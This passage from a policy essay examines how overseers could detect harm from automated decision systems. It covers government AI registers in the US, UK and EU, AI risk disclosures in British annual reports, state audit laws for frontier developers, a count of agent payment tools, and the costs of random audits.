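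The new wording creates a problem with decision support, because an official who accepts nearly all of an AI system's recommendations can still say that their own judgement was the principal basis for the decision. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had moved out of the higher-risk category, nine of them for law enforcement at the Department of Justice. For more than half of the 32, the stated reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

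Hiring is another example. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that the federal personnel office says AI that helps evaluate job applicants is unlikely to need the stricter risk management. Rejected applicants rarely find out how the employer compared them with others, so complaints are unlikely to make up for the lighter checks.

Agencies classified 445 uses as high-impact in 2025. More than 85% of those already deployed lacked some of the required information about safeguards, such as testing, monitoring or a way to appeal. The safeguards may exist even where the information is missing, but outsiders cannot tell, though inspectors sometimes can. The inspector general of the Small Business Administration, which supports small companies, concluded that the agency needed to classify its high-impact uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another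 push to step up its AI game* (2026). This kind of oversight looks for problems without waiting for complaints, and in this case it checked the register itself.

Even a complete American entry would leave out much of what an overseer needs, because the form has no field for how many decisions the system makes, how often they are wrong or whether a person approves each one. It does record when a use became operational, which would help researchers test whether less visible work was automated first.

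Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard asks public bodies to describe tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that deal with people directly. The government made it mandatory for central departments in February 2024, but only 33 records had appeared by January 2025, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. Departments had probably not finished reporting, so the number reflects slow compliance more than how many tools they used. The requirement is a policy rather than a statute, so a later government could drop it without Parliament's approval.

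The EU's database has the strongest legal basis for covering private companies, because the AI Act requires developers to register most systems for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and deciding on benefits. Public authorities must also register their use of these systems, but private firms that only use them need not. An outsider could therefore learn that a company sells software for screening job applicants, but not which employers have bought it.

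Registration was due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for these uses until as late as December 2027. Under the Act's original text, a system already on the market when the rules start must comply only if its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Early systems, which matter for working out where automation began, are therefore the most likely to escape registration.

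### What companies tell their shareholders

Annual reports cover more of private business than any of these registers. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to classify passages about AI in 9,821 annual reports published by British listed companies since 2020. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025.

Few of those mentions were informative. Jaworski and Sutton counted a disclosure as substantive if it described a specific way AI could cause harm and gave concrete details, such as a named system, a control or a measurable target. For example, a company might say how much it had spent to make three particular systems comply with the AI Act. Only 4.3% of the 2025 reports met that standard. Most of the others named an area of risk, such as regulation, without explaining how the harm might occur or what the company was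 doing about it.

The model found possible accounts of past AI-caused incidents in seven of the 9,821 reports, and the researchers confirmed incidents in four of them after reading the passages. These figures are very weak evidence about how often AI causes harm. Companies write annual reports for investors, and an insurer that wrongly refuses a patient's claim may not regard the refusal as a loss worth reporting. Describing an incident in detail can also invite lawsuits.

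Weaker scrutiny seems to go with less disclosure. In 2025, 57.8% of reports from companies on the London Stock Exchange's Main Market mentioned AI risk, compared with 6.4% on AIM, its lightly regulated market for smaller companies. Jaworski and Sutton think the lighter rules are a likely reason, along with differences in size and resources. The difference in reported AI use is much too small to account for this ninefold gap, since 30.4% of AIM reports described using AI, against 55.6% on the Main Market. But the researchers had far fewer AIM reports and did not separately check the model's accuracy on them.

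From 2026, Britain's corporate governance code will require boards to declare whether their important internal controls have worked. This may lead them to make more specific statements about AI, though the code does not apply to AIM companies.

### Audits and incident reports for AI developers

Laws increasingly require AI developers to disclose specific information about safety. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries matter because AI companies use agents heavily in work that outsiders cannot watch.

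Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An auditor can look for problems that the company has missed or would rather not report, so the law is closer to a police patrol than California's is.

Six companies have promised to act sooner. In a White House accord signed in September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may choose auditors before knowing exactly what the auditors should check. The commitments are voluntary, and an auditor that depends on a company for fees has a reason to avoid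 upsetting it.

These measures would do little about the two invented systems. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers only the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If each of the 20,000 people wronged by a benefits system lost $5,000, the total would be $100 million, spread over thousands of separate decisions. The laws also apply to the company that develops a model, but the insurer or agency that uses it decides whether to stop reviewing claims. Audits of developers are useful for dangerous models, but they don't replace checks on how other organisations use ordinary ones.

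Responsibility becomes harder to assign when agents from different organisations deal with each other. Reid and colleagues warn that these interactions can produce failures that no single organisation's controls cover. A buyer's agent and a supplier's agent might each follow its owner's rules but repeatedly misinterpret the other's offers. An auditor with access to only one company's records could easily miss the cause.

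### Counting the tools that move money

Regulators can sometimes find out what agents are beginning to do without asking the agents' operators. In a trial with British financial authorities, Stein searched public collections of agent software for payment tools. These tools come in packages called servers, and a language model identified which ones could make payments. Their number rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, doubling about every two and a half months.

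This kind of patrol takes little work because the collections are public and software does most of the reading. Regulators can also use download records to decide where to look next. Stein found, for example, that one tool for executing financial trades was downloaded mainly in Cyprus. A regulator there could use that finding to choose which firms to question.

The number of servers is a poor measure of how much money agents move. Coding agents have made publishing a tool much easier. They helped create 62% of the new servers in Stein's collection by February 2026, up from 6% a year earlier. Many payment tools may have few users. The count also misses banks' private tools and agents that pay through a web browser. Stein expects the method to stop working if agents start building their own tools as needed.

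The trial is therefore better at showing that a new capability has arrived than at measuring its use. A regulator that saw the rise in payment tools in 2025 could have asked banks and payment companies about agents before any customer complained, but it would still have needed their records to find out whether people were approving the payments.

### Where to send the inspectors

People who disagree about which fields automate first would send inspectors to different places.

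| View of what comes first | Where to look first | What that could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fields with weak scrutiny | Back offices, military planning and other systems outsiders rarely see | Serious errors in well-known systems |
| Easy tasks with cheap errors | Systems whose mistakes would be most costly | Small errors repeated millions of times |
| People with little power | Welfare, housing and immigration decisions | People with power who do not know a machine decided |
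| Visible consumer products | Chatbots, driverless taxis and personal agents | Private systems used by organisations |

Costly mistakes here include those that mainly harm outsiders.

A small random audit of every large system makes sense under all four views. It would catch common errors in both obscure and well-known systems, without relying on the victims' knowledge or influence. Inspectors could then spend the rest of their time on the fields they consider most dangerous. If they also recorded when each system started and who approved its decisions, they would gradually learn which view was right. They should include some offices where people still make the decisions, to find out whether the software makes more mistakes than the staff it replaced.

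Audits require records, so a duty to keep them is also justified whichever view is correct. For each decision, an inspector needs to know what information the software received, what it recommended, and whether a person changed the result. Will (2026), in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, reports that the National Archives exempts American agencies from keeping records of AI used for "personal convenience". The exemption is sensible when an employee asks a chatbot to tidy up a private note, but it would be a problem if an official used a chatbot to help judge an application and treated the exchange as a convenience.

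Telling benefit claimants, patients and job applicants that software helped to decide their case would give them a better chance to complain, particularly if the notice gave the reason for the decision and explained how to appeal. In online advertising, a notice for every auction would be useless because people would receive hundreds a day about decisions worth a fraction of a cent, so sampling is the better method.

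Some systems, like Knight Capital's order router, act too fast for either complaints or later audits to prevent serious harm. Automatic limits like those in the market access rule can stop such a system while it runs, and an inspector's job is to test whether the limits work.

Inspectors' time is probably the largest cost of patrols. If checking one decision takes half an hour, an audit of 500 takes 250 hours. Auditing all 445 high-impact uses in the American inventory once a year would take about 62 full-time inspectors, not counting travel, training or arguments about the findings. A national government could afford that, but not the same audit of every private company. A regulator could begin with 100 decisions per system and return only where it found more errors than expected.

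Companies also worry about trade secrets. An inspector can examine a system confidentially and publish only its error rate, the number of decisions it made and any order to fix it, much as bank examiners keep most of what they see private. But outsiders then have to trust the inspector, and METR's readers already face this problem with the passages Anthropic redacted. That trust would be easier to justify if a second inspector repeated some of the audits.

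Security is a stronger reason for secrecy. Publishing the warning signs that a fraud-detection system uses would help fraudsters avoid them, and details of targeting software could help an enemy hide. But inspectors with clearance could still review a random sample of cases afterward. Directive 3000.09 concentrates on weapons, so a military audit would also need to cover planning software. It would need to check how long officers spent on each target as well as whether they approved it.
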